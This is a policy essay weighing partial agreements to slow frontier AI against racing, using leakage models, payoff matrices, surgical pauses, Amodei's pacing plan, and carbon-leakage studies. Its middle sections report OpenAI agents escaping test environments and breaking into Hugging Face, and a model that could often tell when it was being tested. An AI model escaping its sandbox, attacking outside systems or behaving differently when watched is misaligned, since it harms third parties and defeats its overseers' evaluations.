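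Karnofsky also worries about an effect that does not require leakage. If careful people leave the field, work on protective measures slows down, and the careless labs may have relied on that work. In the example, total risk would return to 150 if each unit of the careless labs' development became 50% riskier, even if they did no more of it than before. The agreement itself would have raised p(outsider), or the risk ratio.

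Both versions assume that developers comply out of conscience and that the conscientious ones are also safer. The second also assumes that these developers stop working on AI entirely, but a developer that pauses training can keep its staff. UA.News reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to alignment, safety and monitoring during its delay, and is reassigning more than 100 other employees. If a company pauses, Irving likewise wants it to move its people to alignment and products instead of firing them.

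Karnofsky thought a moratorium on larger training runs would probably be good if the United States legislated it with broad public support, even if domestic enforcement was weak at first and there was no sign yet of international enforcement. He expected the law to send other countries a strong signal that the threat was serious. He thought a pause would be bad if it rested on executive orders that the next administration would probably overturn, with patchy enforcement and no effect on chips or algorithms. He had little confidence in either judgement. Both pauses would have bound only one country, so the difference between them lay in how firmly they bound it. By the same reasoning, a worldwide agreement that relied on trust because nobody could verify it might also fail.

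### Pressure on outsiders could lead to war

Members who fear an outsider's project may try to stop it. The MIRI Technical Governance Team writes that partial adoption would require "ever more invasive and destabilizing countermeasures". The countermeasures in its own proposal escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks, then to seizing or disabling hardware and, in extreme cases, destroying hardware and models. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published online to accompany Yudkowsky and Soares's book, would oblige members to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to prevent development in states outside the treaty.

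Belrose expects pausing countries to be tempted to go to war before outsiders' research advances too far. She cites Yudkowsky's earlier argument that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

Both break-even conditions leave out the risk of war, which has to be added to the total. In the earlier example, an agreement cut total risk from 0.210 to 0.174. If the agreement also raised the chance of a war as bad as the AI catastrophe by more than 0.036, it would be worse than none. Only the increase counts, because an unrestrained race could also lead to war. A state that thought its rival was about to build superintelligence would have reason to attack the project whether or not an agreement existed.

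The risk added by coercion depends on which states are outside the agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Abecassis compares it to a defensive military alliance of former rivals facing an urgent common threat. Few outsiders could retaliate on a large scale against such a coalition. But an alliance of democracies that tried to stop China's AI development by force would be attacking a nuclear power. The danger of war is therefore a much stronger objection to an agreement without China than to one that omits only smaller states.

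This danger is worse if members believe that one reckless outsider is enough to cause a catastrophe. The MIRI Technical Governance Team cites North Korea as a precedent for dealing with states that defy the rules. But North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons, and crippling sanctions did not make it give them up. If a single success would be catastrophic, members would have to act before they were sure what an outsider was building. They might then attack a harmless project, or provoke a war over one that was years from success.

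Coercion also changes the other arguments. Sanctions and chip controls that work reduce leakage and keep outsiders further behind. An agreement that leaves outsiders alone avoids the risk of war but allows more leakage. An opponent therefore can't assume in the same scenario both that outsiders race ahead unhindered and that members stop them by force. Both harms could still occur to some degree if members provoked a conflict but failed to stop the outsiders' project.

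### Which opponents would accept a wider agreement

Shulman objects to narrow coverage. He told 80,000 Hours that he might view a pause differently if all the great powers backed it in a binding international agreement, and he sees a stronger case for pausing once AI is closer to the critical stage. Karnofsky went further and wrote that, if it were up to him, the world would pause immediately under global regulation. The MIRI Technical Governance Team wants near-universal membership but concludes that partial adoption is workable if the coalition controls advanced chips and the means of making them.

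Belrose opposes even a global pause. She doubts that governments could agree to one, and she thinks the institutions needed to enforce it would greatly increase the risk of permanent global tyranny. She also argues that a pause would hold back alignment research by confining researchers to weaker models. These objections don't depend on leakage, so evidence of a low leakage rate would rebut only part of her case.

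Shulman's position leaves open whether a narrow agreement could be worthwhile as a step towards a broad one. In his comment on Sharpe's essay, he warned against intermediate goals that make global arrangements only slightly more likely and leave the world much worse off if those arrangements fail. A partial agreement that lost much of the lead would therefore have to make a great-power deal substantially more likely, while a much smaller improvement could justify losing a few weeks.

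## The case that a leaky agreement is better than none

Supporters of partial agreements need only show that leakage stays below the break-even point. Most models of the Kyoto Protocol estimate leakage of 5 to 40 percent. If AI development leaked at 5 percent, an agreement would fail the volume condition only if outsiders' work was more than 20 times as risky as members' work. At 40 percent, it would fail only if outsiders' work was more than two and a half times as risky.

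That does not reassure people who fear losing first place, because outsiders can overtake members even if nothing leaks. The simplest reply is that many rules are too light to change who is first.

### What light rules cost

Scott Alexander made this case in his 2025 Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. His main examples were two state bills, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. He says such bills require the largest developers to publish safety policies, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, report dangerous results and not punish whistleblowers.

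His estimate starts with testing. He put the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test AI models, at $5 million and $15 million, and allowed $25 million for a company to do similar work. He expected OpenAI's GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so testing would add at most 0.1 percent. People at AI labs told him that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests themselves, and suggested a total of about 1 percent of training costs. He added perhaps another 1 percent for outside audits and checks on the location of chips, the rules he expected campaigners to seek next.

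Alexander then compared this cost with America's compute advantage over China, which he put at about ten to one and equated with a lead of one to two years. If training costs 2 percent more, a developer that could have trained a model ten times larger than China's best can train one about 9.8 times larger. Assuming that the lead grows with the logarithm of the compute ratio, that shortens the lead by three to six days. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, has argued that "every month counts" because the US lead is only six to nine months. Even by that standard, losing a few days would matter little.

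The tenfold figure is uncertain, but the conclusion hardly depends on it. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) puts the US share of compute capacity at 77 percent and China's at 12 percent, or about six to one. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, uses nine to one, and ChinaTalk puts the top US labs' compute at roughly 16 times that of Chinese labs. A 2 percent cost barely changes any of these ratios. The 1 percent figure is weaker, because it comes from informal conversations and expresses delay as a monetary cost. A safety test that holds up a training run for a month sets the developer back a month, even if the test costs little.

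Alexander also considers a case in which each rule costs ten times his estimate and there are ten such rules. Training would then cost twice as much, which would halve the tenfold advantage and, on the same conversion, use up about four to seven months of the lead. He accepts that costs this large might decide a close race, but argues that chip exports matter far more. He cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if smuggling stopped, 10 times as much if it continued, and only about twice as much if Washington allowed large sales of advanced chips. He adds that safety rules might even widen the lead, since secure data centres keep out spies and chip tracking makes smuggling harder.

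The estimate leaves out most of what people now mean by pacing, including training delays, caps on research compute and limits on capabilities. Alexander sets aside a full pause because most of its advocates want a mutual one. He makes the same point in Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue in which the opponent keeps mishearing "bilateral" as "unilateral". He also excludes rules on how organisations use AI, such as Colorado's 2024 act, and thinks they could do real damage because China hopes to win on applications. He concedes that future safety rules might be strict enough to slow American developers substantially, perhaps just as China solves its chip shortage.

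A rule that barely slows members also gains little time, so its benefit has to come from making their work safer. Even a very small safety improvement can be enough. In the earlier first-builder example, a light rule that lowered q from 0.900 to 0.895 would reduce total risk if it also cut p(member) from 0.20 to below 0.1994.

Stronger restraints would shorten the American lead by months. ChinaTalk cites an Institute for Progress estimate that a 16-fold compute advantage should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months. That advantage is four doublings, so at the same rate American labs would lose a little over three months of lead if they gave up half their compute. Parrack thinks the United States can tolerate a cap on research compute, partly because sprinting also causes delays. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months. Pacing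 would recover some of the lost time only if it prevented such setbacks.

### Being first without being in control

A lead in AI protects nobody if the leader cannot control what it builds. *Against racing to AGI*, by the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), develops this objection for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. Advocates of racing expect the winner to gain a decisive strategic advantage, or enough superiority to dominate everyone else, but a state has that advantage only while it controls its AI. If AI systems rapidly improved their successors, the leader might pull far ahead, but that speed would also make the leader more likely to lose control.

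They add that a small lead may not be enough for dominance, and that a rival can steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres. Even a leader whose AI did as intended would face other dangers, including a preventive war, misuse by whoever controlled the system, and a gradual handover of power to AI without anyone deciding on it.

The leaders' record in 2026 gives this argument some support. OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Parrack reports that the company has notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned agent activity. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* describes safety tests in which Astra, an OpenAI model, could tell about half the time that it was being tested. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and the company released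 it anyway. These cases suggest that p(member) is well above zero, but they do not show that it is as high as p(outsider).

### What the leader would do without an agreement

Opponents of partial agreements often compare them with a future in which the leader keeps its lead and uses it well. In May 2026, Anthropic described a version of that future in which America defends its compute advantage, democracies set the rules for AI, and the chances of engaging China on safety are at their best.

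No single developer holds the American lead. The top American labs are so close together that if one spent six months on caution, another would pass it long before China caught up. 80,000 Hours argues that this is why none of them wants to slow down first, and points out that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them. A domestic agreement would let the labs use some of the national lead for caution without losing ground to one another. On this view, p(member) in the case without an agreement should be the value for a developer in a hurry.

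Companies have sometimes slowed down on their own. According to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that slowing had put the company at a real competitive disadvantage. But these pauses are shorter than most supporters of a slowdown want.

Alexander opposes making unilateral stopping the main strategy because he thinks it would damage the chances of a good outcome if a global pause never came. *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, by thezvi, quotes an exchange in which he gives a really good plan without a global pause a better than 90 percent chance of working. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replies that it is "extremely wild" to expect anyone to solve alignment with a lead of 6 to 12 months. Alexander's overall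 estimate of the chance of catastrophe is 25 percent, more than twice the risk he assigns to the good plan. Using that plan as the baseline for judging an agreement therefore assumes better conduct than even Alexander expects.

### The choice between racing and holding back

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the choice as a game between two powers that can each race or hold back. They start with payoffs that an advocate of racing would accept and revise them as they argue. The table gives one side's payoffs.

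| Outcome for one side | Racing advocate's values | Adding the dangers of a race | Doubting that the winner dominates | Adding the gains from cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the racing advocate's values, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither did. Adding the dangers of a race makes the result worse for both sides but gives neither a reason to change course. If the value of racing alone falls to 3, a side whose rival holds back does equally well either way, but racing is still never the worse choice. Only the gains from cooperation turn the game into a stag hunt, in which each side does best to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. The conclusion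 therefore depends heavily on raising the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against reading much into the payoff numbers beyond their order. The order is enough to identify the game, but a government unsure what its rival will do also needs to know the sizes of the payoffs. With the final values, holding back has the higher expected payoff if the chance that the rival holds back is more than one in three. If mutual restraint were worth 3.5 instead of 5, the order would be the same, but that chance would have to be more than two in three.

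If the rival races, racing has a higher payoff than holding back in every version of the matrix (1 versus 0 in the last), so the matrix doesn't support an agreement whose main outsider is certain to race. The two philosophers take no stand on that case. They consider it unrealistic because no country is bound to race and each is more likely to race if its rival does. They also mention that extinction might be much worse than domination by a rival. If that made holding back alone better than a race between both sides, restraint would be the right choice whatever the rival did. The payoffs measure each power's own interest, so a partial agreement could lower total risk and still leave a member worse off.

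### Whether China would race on

In a 2026 Council on Foreign Relations interview, *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society, argues against the claim that China would keep going and win if America slowed, because the two countries have different goals. China's AI Plus plan aims to spread AI through about 70 percent of industry within four or five years, and he thinks only one or two Chinese labs share the American focus on AGI.

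Graylin's best evidence is that China declined to buy Nvidia's H200 chips when Washington offered to allow it, even though he considers them about twice as good as what Huawei makes. He argues that a country racing to AGI would have bought them, but Beijing preferred to protect the market for its own chipmakers. He also points out that China regulates AI more than the United States or Europe does. China's regulator has checked more than 700 models before release, and developers are liable for harm.

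Neither fact shows that China would slow down. Refusing foreign chips is also consistent with a plan to race later using domestic ones. The rules that Graylin describes deal mainly with content, labelling and harm to users, and he says they have not slowed China much. That is better evidence that a country can regulate AI without slowing down much than that China would accept a slowdown. A country can also come close to the frontier without aiming at AGI. Graylin describes a Chinese food-delivery company that used 50,000 Huawei chips to train a model only a few months behind America's.

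If Graylin is right, leakage to China would be low, because Chinese developers would follow their own plans whatever America did. China is less likely to match American restraint. At a forum in Hong Kong in December, senior Chinese AI figures rejected the American calls for a slowdown. Gao Wen, a member of a national advisory committee on AI strategy, told the forum that "Development is paramount", the Free Press Journal reports. But he accepted restrictions on systems that could rewrite their own goals, and the panel saw room for cooperation on safety. Distrust of American motives is another obstacle, as Chinese experts interviewed by Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, regard the calls for a slowdown as part of an effort to contain China.

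### What delay is worth

If any outsider can eventually build a fatal system, members who stop may only postpone the catastrophe. People would still gain extra months of life, but the chance of catastrophe falls only if somebody uses the time to lower it.

If outsiders carry on unchanged, they will reach a given capability when they would have anyway, so an agreement can delay it by no more than the members' lead. For a complete American halt, the maximum delay is about six or seven months on ChinaTalk's estimate, or longer if Chinese labs slow down without American models to copy. The AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Members' restraint could not achieve that unless it also slowed outsiders or led them to join.

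A shorter delay can still help safety research. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next replaces it. Advocates of racing object, as Belrose does, that a slowdown confines alignment researchers to weaker models, which can also do less of the research themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that safety depends on how much safety work is complete when AI reaches each level of capability, and that slower development allows more of it.

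However, if outsiders build the dangerous system, they have to adopt the results. In the earlier example with q at 0.4, a drop in p(outsider) from 0.30 to only 0.27 would be enough for the agreement to break even.

Defences built during a delay can help regardless of who builds advanced AI first. In his introduction to Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, the economics blogger Noah Smith suggests that a delay could allow better security around biological laboratories, since he fears that AI will help someone design a lethal virus. Parrack would use the time to protect American AI labs against espionage, because a lead that China could steal overnight is "functionally illusory". But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, doubt that quick fixes could take them to level four or five within months.

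Legislation and diplomacy also take time, and faster AI progress does little to speed them up. The Institute for Progress recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare ways to verify compliance. Governments could begin that work before any slowdown, and Fist and Khan favour starting now because it would do little harm if the risks turned out to be exaggerated.

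Delay does nothing to reduce the risk if the time goes unused, and it may help the other side. Alexander points out that if a treaty stopped both countries from building AI but let China keep developing chips, China would be better placed when the treaty ended. He expects China to compete seriously on compute by about 2035 and probably to move well ahead after that.

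## The case for restraint only as far as the lead allows

Many people who want AI to slow down also think it matters who builds the most dangerous systems first. They argue that members should use some of their lead to work on safety, but slow down by less than the full lead so that no outsider overtakes them. In the first-builder formula, this lowers p(member) and leaves q almost unchanged.

### The surgical pause

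Scott Alexander called this idea a surgical pause in *Pause For Thought*, his Astral Codex Ten account of the 2023 debate in which Belrose took part. He distinguished it from simply asking AI companies to stop for six months. The pause would begin just before AI becomes dangerous, because alignment researchers learn more by experimenting on more advanced models, and it would last slightly less than the lead. If the West were about to build dangerous AI and China were two years behind, Alexander wrote, the right length would seem to be 1.9999 years.

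That figure assumes China's pace doesn't change in response. If leakage made Chinese development 20 percent faster, China would close a two-year gap in 20 months, and a pause of almost two years would put it ahead. If Chinese labs slowed by 20 percent because they had no new American models to copy, the pause could last nearly 30 months. Modest leakage therefore shortens the safe pause but doesn't rule one out.

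Members could also slow down without stopping. At half speed, a six-month lead would last a year, but members would still reach any given capability only six months later than planned.

Alexander's main reservation is that members might not know how close dangerous AI is or how large their lead is. Supporters of the surgical pause advise great caution about both. To see why caution about the lead makes sense, suppose the lead is equally likely to be 6 or 24 months, an average of 15. Without a pause, members are certain to be first, p(member) is 0.20 and p(outsider) is 0.30. Each month of pause cuts p(member) by 0.005.

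| Length of pause | q | p(member) | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Just under 6 months | 1.0 | 0.170 | 0.170 |
| 15 months | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.213 |
| Just under 24 months | 0.5 | 0.080 | 0.190 |

A pause as long as the average lead is worse than no pause, because an outsider has an even chance of overtaking the members. Members do best if they plan for the shortest lead they might have.

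Caution about timing is harder to put into practice. Members who pause early use up time that Shulman thinks they will need more later, and members who wait may pass the dangerous point without noticing. Alexander thought the strategy probably counted against a six-month pause starting in 2023.

The available time also depends on who takes part. Astral Codex Ten points out that the leading lab could carry out a surgical pause alone but would gain more time if other labs and governments cooperated. If every American lab were bound, the pause could last only as long as the American lead over China.

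### Amodei's plan for pacing

By September 2026, Dario Amodei thought the right moment to slow down had come. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents could take over the internet.

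He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible and verifiable.

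Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. The others depend on rivals and governments.

According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei argued that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies. He wanted to restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, protect models better against theft, and act against unauthorised distillation. These measures would make the lead last longer. He hoped to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, but he puts the lead at a year or less, so members' restraint alone can't gain two years. Chinese developers would have to slow down as well, either by agreement or because they had fewer chips and models to work with.

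The conditions may also make agreement with China harder. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes a Global Times article that treats the September plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI through technological barriers and to keep China out of AI governance. President Trump also rejected the slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins".

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, keeps the same conditions. He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. He also denies that his strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He wants Anthropic to influence the industry by example, and he thinks this works better when the company is ahead. He concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". If so, a slower Anthropic might slow its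 rivals a little, which would be negative leakage.

The essay outlines a federal law. Companies would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, submit to outside testing, and accept embedded evaluators. The authorities could block a model that reached a given level of capability without matching safety and security. The law would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains that a company would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and that a regulator could extend the wait.

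Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of this rule on itself. During that time, staff may use the new model for safety and security research if they have confirmed that it is safe to use internally, but not for research aimed at making its successors more capable. This gives human researchers time to study the model before using it to help build another.

Anthropic's six-week delay applies to pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training. No incident prompted it, and Amodei says he will extend it if security and alignment have not improved enough by January. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" when American labs are so close together. The company has also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better.

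A six-week delay is equal to nearly half of a three-month lead over another American lab, but only about 12 to 23 percent of a lead of 6 to 12 months over China. The actual loss is probably less, since smaller-scale research continues. But each week of delay gives up more when progress is faster. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay gives up as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have at the earlier pace.

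The proposed legal waiting period would use up some of the lead each time a company trained a qualifying model. If a company trained three such models in a year, the waiting periods would cover 180 to 270 days. The company would lose much less time than that, because people could keep working with older models. But losing even a third of that time would set it back two to three months a year. A lead of 6 to 12 months could run out in a few years unless China slowed down too or the United States found ways to extend its lead. A permanent waiting period is therefore harder to justify by the present lead than a single delay.

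### What competitors did in the meantime

Google did not appear to be waiting. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google says the last of them, Neon, ranks first on a coding index run by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. The day before Amodei's second essay came out, Google DeepMind attributed Gemini's progress to self-improvement, according to Constantin.

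This is leakage only if Google did more because Anthropic held back, and the dates make that unlikely for these models. Tech Trenches traces the first public notice of the training delay to Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October, in which the company said it had recently put off a new base model "for more than a month". Google had started releasing Gemini 4 by then and had almost certainly begun work on the later versions.

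A Google training run brought forward after October, or extra chips bought to serve customers who had left Anthropic, would be better evidence of leakage. Anthropic's hold on new releases is more likely than its training delay to drive customers away, but the hold is too recent to judge its effect.

Hours after the second essay appeared, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, its president, responded by suggesting flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). OpenAI gave up little by suggesting this, so the statement is only weak evidence that Anthropic's example changed anything.

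### A promise that came to depend on the lead

Concern about rivals had already changed what Anthropic promised. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages the risks of increasingly capable models, used to include a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. A new version without that pledge took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

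Anthropic's old pledge to pause depended only on the danger of its own work. Under the new policy, Anthropic also considers what a pause would achieve. If a competitor is a few weeks behind, a pause by Anthropic would barely delay the next dangerous model and would change who built it. This first-builder argument works only if the competitor is less careful.

The change has some merit, because a company under commercial pressure may break a promise to stop regardless of what its rivals do, and a promise it is willing to keep could be worth more. But conditional promises can weaken one another. If Anthropic declines to pause because OpenAI is close behind, and releases a high-risk system without the safeguards that OpenAI requires, OpenAI can invoke the exception in its 2025 framework and relax its own rules. Both companies would then continue without violating their policies.

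Anthropic's later conduct does not fit the February rule neatly. Tech Trenches describes a June pledge to slow down only if every rival did the same. The autumn delay had no such condition, although Amodei estimated that the company had little lead to lose. Anthropic had also held back its Mythos model from February to June, which he later said had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The company has sometimes given up some of its lead voluntarily, but outsiders can't count on it to do so again.

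### The AI Futures Project's four plans

The AI Futures Project sorts the options by who slows down and how. Marsh's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* describes the four plans the group uses internally. The article is a guest post on the group's blog, but Marsh says most of its staff tentatively agree with him.

| Plan | Who directs development | How the lead is used |
|---|---|---|
| A | The United States and China, under a verified agreement | Both slow down, so neither has to rely on a lead |
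| B | The US government, without a strong international agreement | It builds a lead of at least a year and spends it on alignment research |
| C | Companies somewhat concerned about alignment | They gather computing power and speed up first, to gain time for alignment later |
| D | Companies in a race whose leader is unconcerned | A handful of employees work on the risks |

Marsh ranks Plan A well above Plan B, and Plan B above C and D. His wording is loose, but he seems to mean that Plan A would at least halve the risk of a takeover by AI or by a small group of people compared with Plan B. He also thinks Plan A is the least likely to happen and C or D the most likely.

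Plan B is the surgical pause carried out by a government. It requires a larger lead than the United States has, by most estimates. Marsh expects the government to sabotage projects that refuse to cooperate, including Chinese ones, and he sees no good way out of the race that follows. The United States could use its AI to impose its will on China, or hand control to AI systems that it can't fully trust. China might escalate to war before either happened. The two countries could still make a deal, but it would be harder to verify after years of secretive chip production.

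He is therefore much less sure than Amodei that a bigger lead is desirable. It would give the United States more time to work on safety, and it might lead China to negotiate for fear of losing. But it might also convince Washington that it doesn't need a deal. The AI Futures staff disagree among themselves about whether export controls do more good than harm. If Plan A is so much safer than Plan B, a measure that lengthens the lead by a few months but makes Plan A much less likely could raise total risk.

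### Who judges the lead, and what happens when it runs out

Any developer can say its lead is too small to permit a pause. Nobody can measure the lead exactly, and the developers with the best information have a commercial interest in the answer. Labs also keep some models private, so a rival may be further along than its latest public release suggests. A developer in second place has no lead, so the rule would not require it to hold back.

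Distrust of the companies makes this problem worse. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agrees with much of Amodei's second essay but says Anthropic has supported only one federal bill, which contained none of the essay's main ideas (quoted in Common Dreams, 2026). He thinks the company's lobbying has consistently favoured racing with as little oversight as possible. An independent body could judge the lead instead, but it would need access to confidential information from several competing labs and reliable intelligence about China.

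Judging when AI has become dangerous may be just as hard. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become, so companies could continue with official approval. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI calls Amodei's waiting periods "too fast" and thinks they would still let the industry come dangerously close to full self-improvement. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar reject the idea that restraint should go only as far as the lead allows. Their bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI in the United States and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules were in place.

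The rule also permits the least restraint when the race is closest. A country two years ahead may pause for almost two years, but one a month ahead may pause for less than a month, even if its AI is more dangerous. And if members use up nearly the whole lead, a rival will be right behind them when they start building the dangerous system, and they will have almost no time to deal with a problem that the pause didn't reveal. Keeping some of the lead in reserve would help, but it would make the pause shorter.

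Staying ahead isn't always worth limiting caution. In the earlier first-builder example, members could give up a large part of their chance of being first before total risk rose. The lead is worth protecting in proportion to how much riskier the outsider is. Two American labs with similar safety practices have little reason to treat the gap between them as a limit on caution. The case for a limit is stronger when the outsider is a state that might misuse advanced AI, which is Amodei's main fear about China.

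Amodei opposes a pause partly because of competition with China, but also because of AI's benefits and because he believes AI can be built safely. The last two reasons would remain even if China joined an agreement. thezvi thinks the American lead is large enough to manage the problem of Chinese competition, and wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that bound every relevant party.

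## How much activity has moved when only some jurisdictions restricted it

All three positions depend on how strongly outsiders would respond to members' restraint. Nobody has measured that for frontier AI, but economists have studied it for carbon emissions, and there is some evidence from computing and scientific research. The results range from no detectable movement to almost complete replacement within months.

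The carbon studies measure leakage in tonnes of carbon dioxide, so their rates already reflect how clean or dirty the replacement activity was. A carbon policy therefore does net harm only if the rate exceeds 100 percent. The share of activity that moved can be much higher or lower than the share of emissions that moved.

### Forecasts from climate models

Most published leakage rates for carbon come from simulations. *Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?* (Branger and Quirion, 2013) collects 310 estimates from 25 modelling studies. Each study compares a simulated world in which some countries cut emissions with one in which they carry on as usual. The estimates average 14 percent and mostly lie between 5 and 25 percent, with a maximum of 41 percent. If the countries that cut emissions also tax imports according to their carbon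 content, the average falls to 6 percent.

Branger and Quirion found that leakage is about 7 percentage points lower if the coalition grows from Europe alone, with 15 percent of world emissions, to China and all the industrialised countries except Russia, with 71 percent. It is about 3 points higher if the modeller assumes that buyers switch easily between different countries' products. Frontier AI is far more concentrated than carbon emissions, so adding a single member to an AI agreement could reduce leakage by more than it would in these carbon models.

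The estimates are similar partly because the models are alike. All but one of the whole-economy models use the same trade database, and Branger and Quirion warn that modellers can adjust their settings after comparing their results with published ones. The sample includes only studies that modelled a tax on imports, and it leaves out Babiker's estimate of 130 percent. When Branger and Quirion wrote, studies of actual carbon policies had not found the leakage that the models predicted.

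### Factories under the European carbon price

The European Union's emissions trading scheme, which began in 2005, requires large industrial plants and power stations to hold a permit for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?* (Colmer, Martin and colleagues, 2024) examines the scheme's effect on French manufacturers, using data from 1996 to 2012.

The scheme covers any site that can burn fuel at a rate of 20 megawatts or more. A firm with one site of 25 megawatts and another of 5 therefore has to take part, while a firm with two sites of 15 megawatts does not, although both have the same total capacity. This rule allowed Colmer and colleagues to match 149 regulated firms with similar unregulated firms in the same industry and compare how the firms in each pair had changed since 2000.

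Relative to their matches, the regulated firms cut emissions by 14 percent in the scheme's first three years and by 16 percent from 2008 to 2012. Colmer and colleagues found no significant change in the firms' output, jobs, imports or value added (revenue minus the cost of materials). Output or jobs should have fallen if customers had moved to unregulated producers. Imports should have risen, or value added fallen, if the firms had started buying in their dirtiest materials. Even if imports rose by as much as the margin of error allows, the increase would explain only about a tenth of the fall in emissions per euro of value added after 2008. The figures cover whole firms, so they would include any production moved from a firm's regulated sites to its unregulated ones. The firms seem mainly to have invested in cleaner equipment.

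However, a real effect could have gone undetected. The estimate for the first three years is compatible with a fall in value added of almost 20 percent, and the estimate for 2008 to 2012 with a fall of up to about 6 percent. Colmer and colleagues also could not observe firms closing, although regulated firms were no more likely than others to drop out of their data. When they accepted only very close matches, they lost almost half of the sample and the fall in emissions was no longer statistically significant.

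The scheme also gave firms little reason to leave, because manufacturers received most of their permits free and the price was rarely above 30 euros a tonne. And comparing firms cannot reveal a change that affects them all, such as the fall in world fuel prices that Branger and Quirion describe as the main source of leakage in the models that include it. The study is therefore good evidence that a modest carbon price did not drive French factories abroad, but weaker evidence that total leakage was low.

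### Power stations on a shared grid

Leakage has been much larger in American electricity generation. The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI) caps carbon dioxide from power stations in a group of north-eastern states. Its members worried about leakage from the start, and their 2005 founding memorandum called for the monitoring reports that RGGI publishes on electricity generation, imports and emissions.

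Fell and Maniloff (2018), in *Leakage in regional environmental policy*, compared changes at power plants in and around the scheme with changes at plants it should not have affected, allowing for coal and gas prices. *Beneficial Leakage* (Maniloff and Fell, 2015), an early summary of the work, reports that coal plants in member states used 10 percentage points less of their capacity. Efficient gas plants used 12 points more in Pennsylvania and 6 points more in Ohio, two neighbouring states outside the scheme. More electricity also flowed out of those two states.

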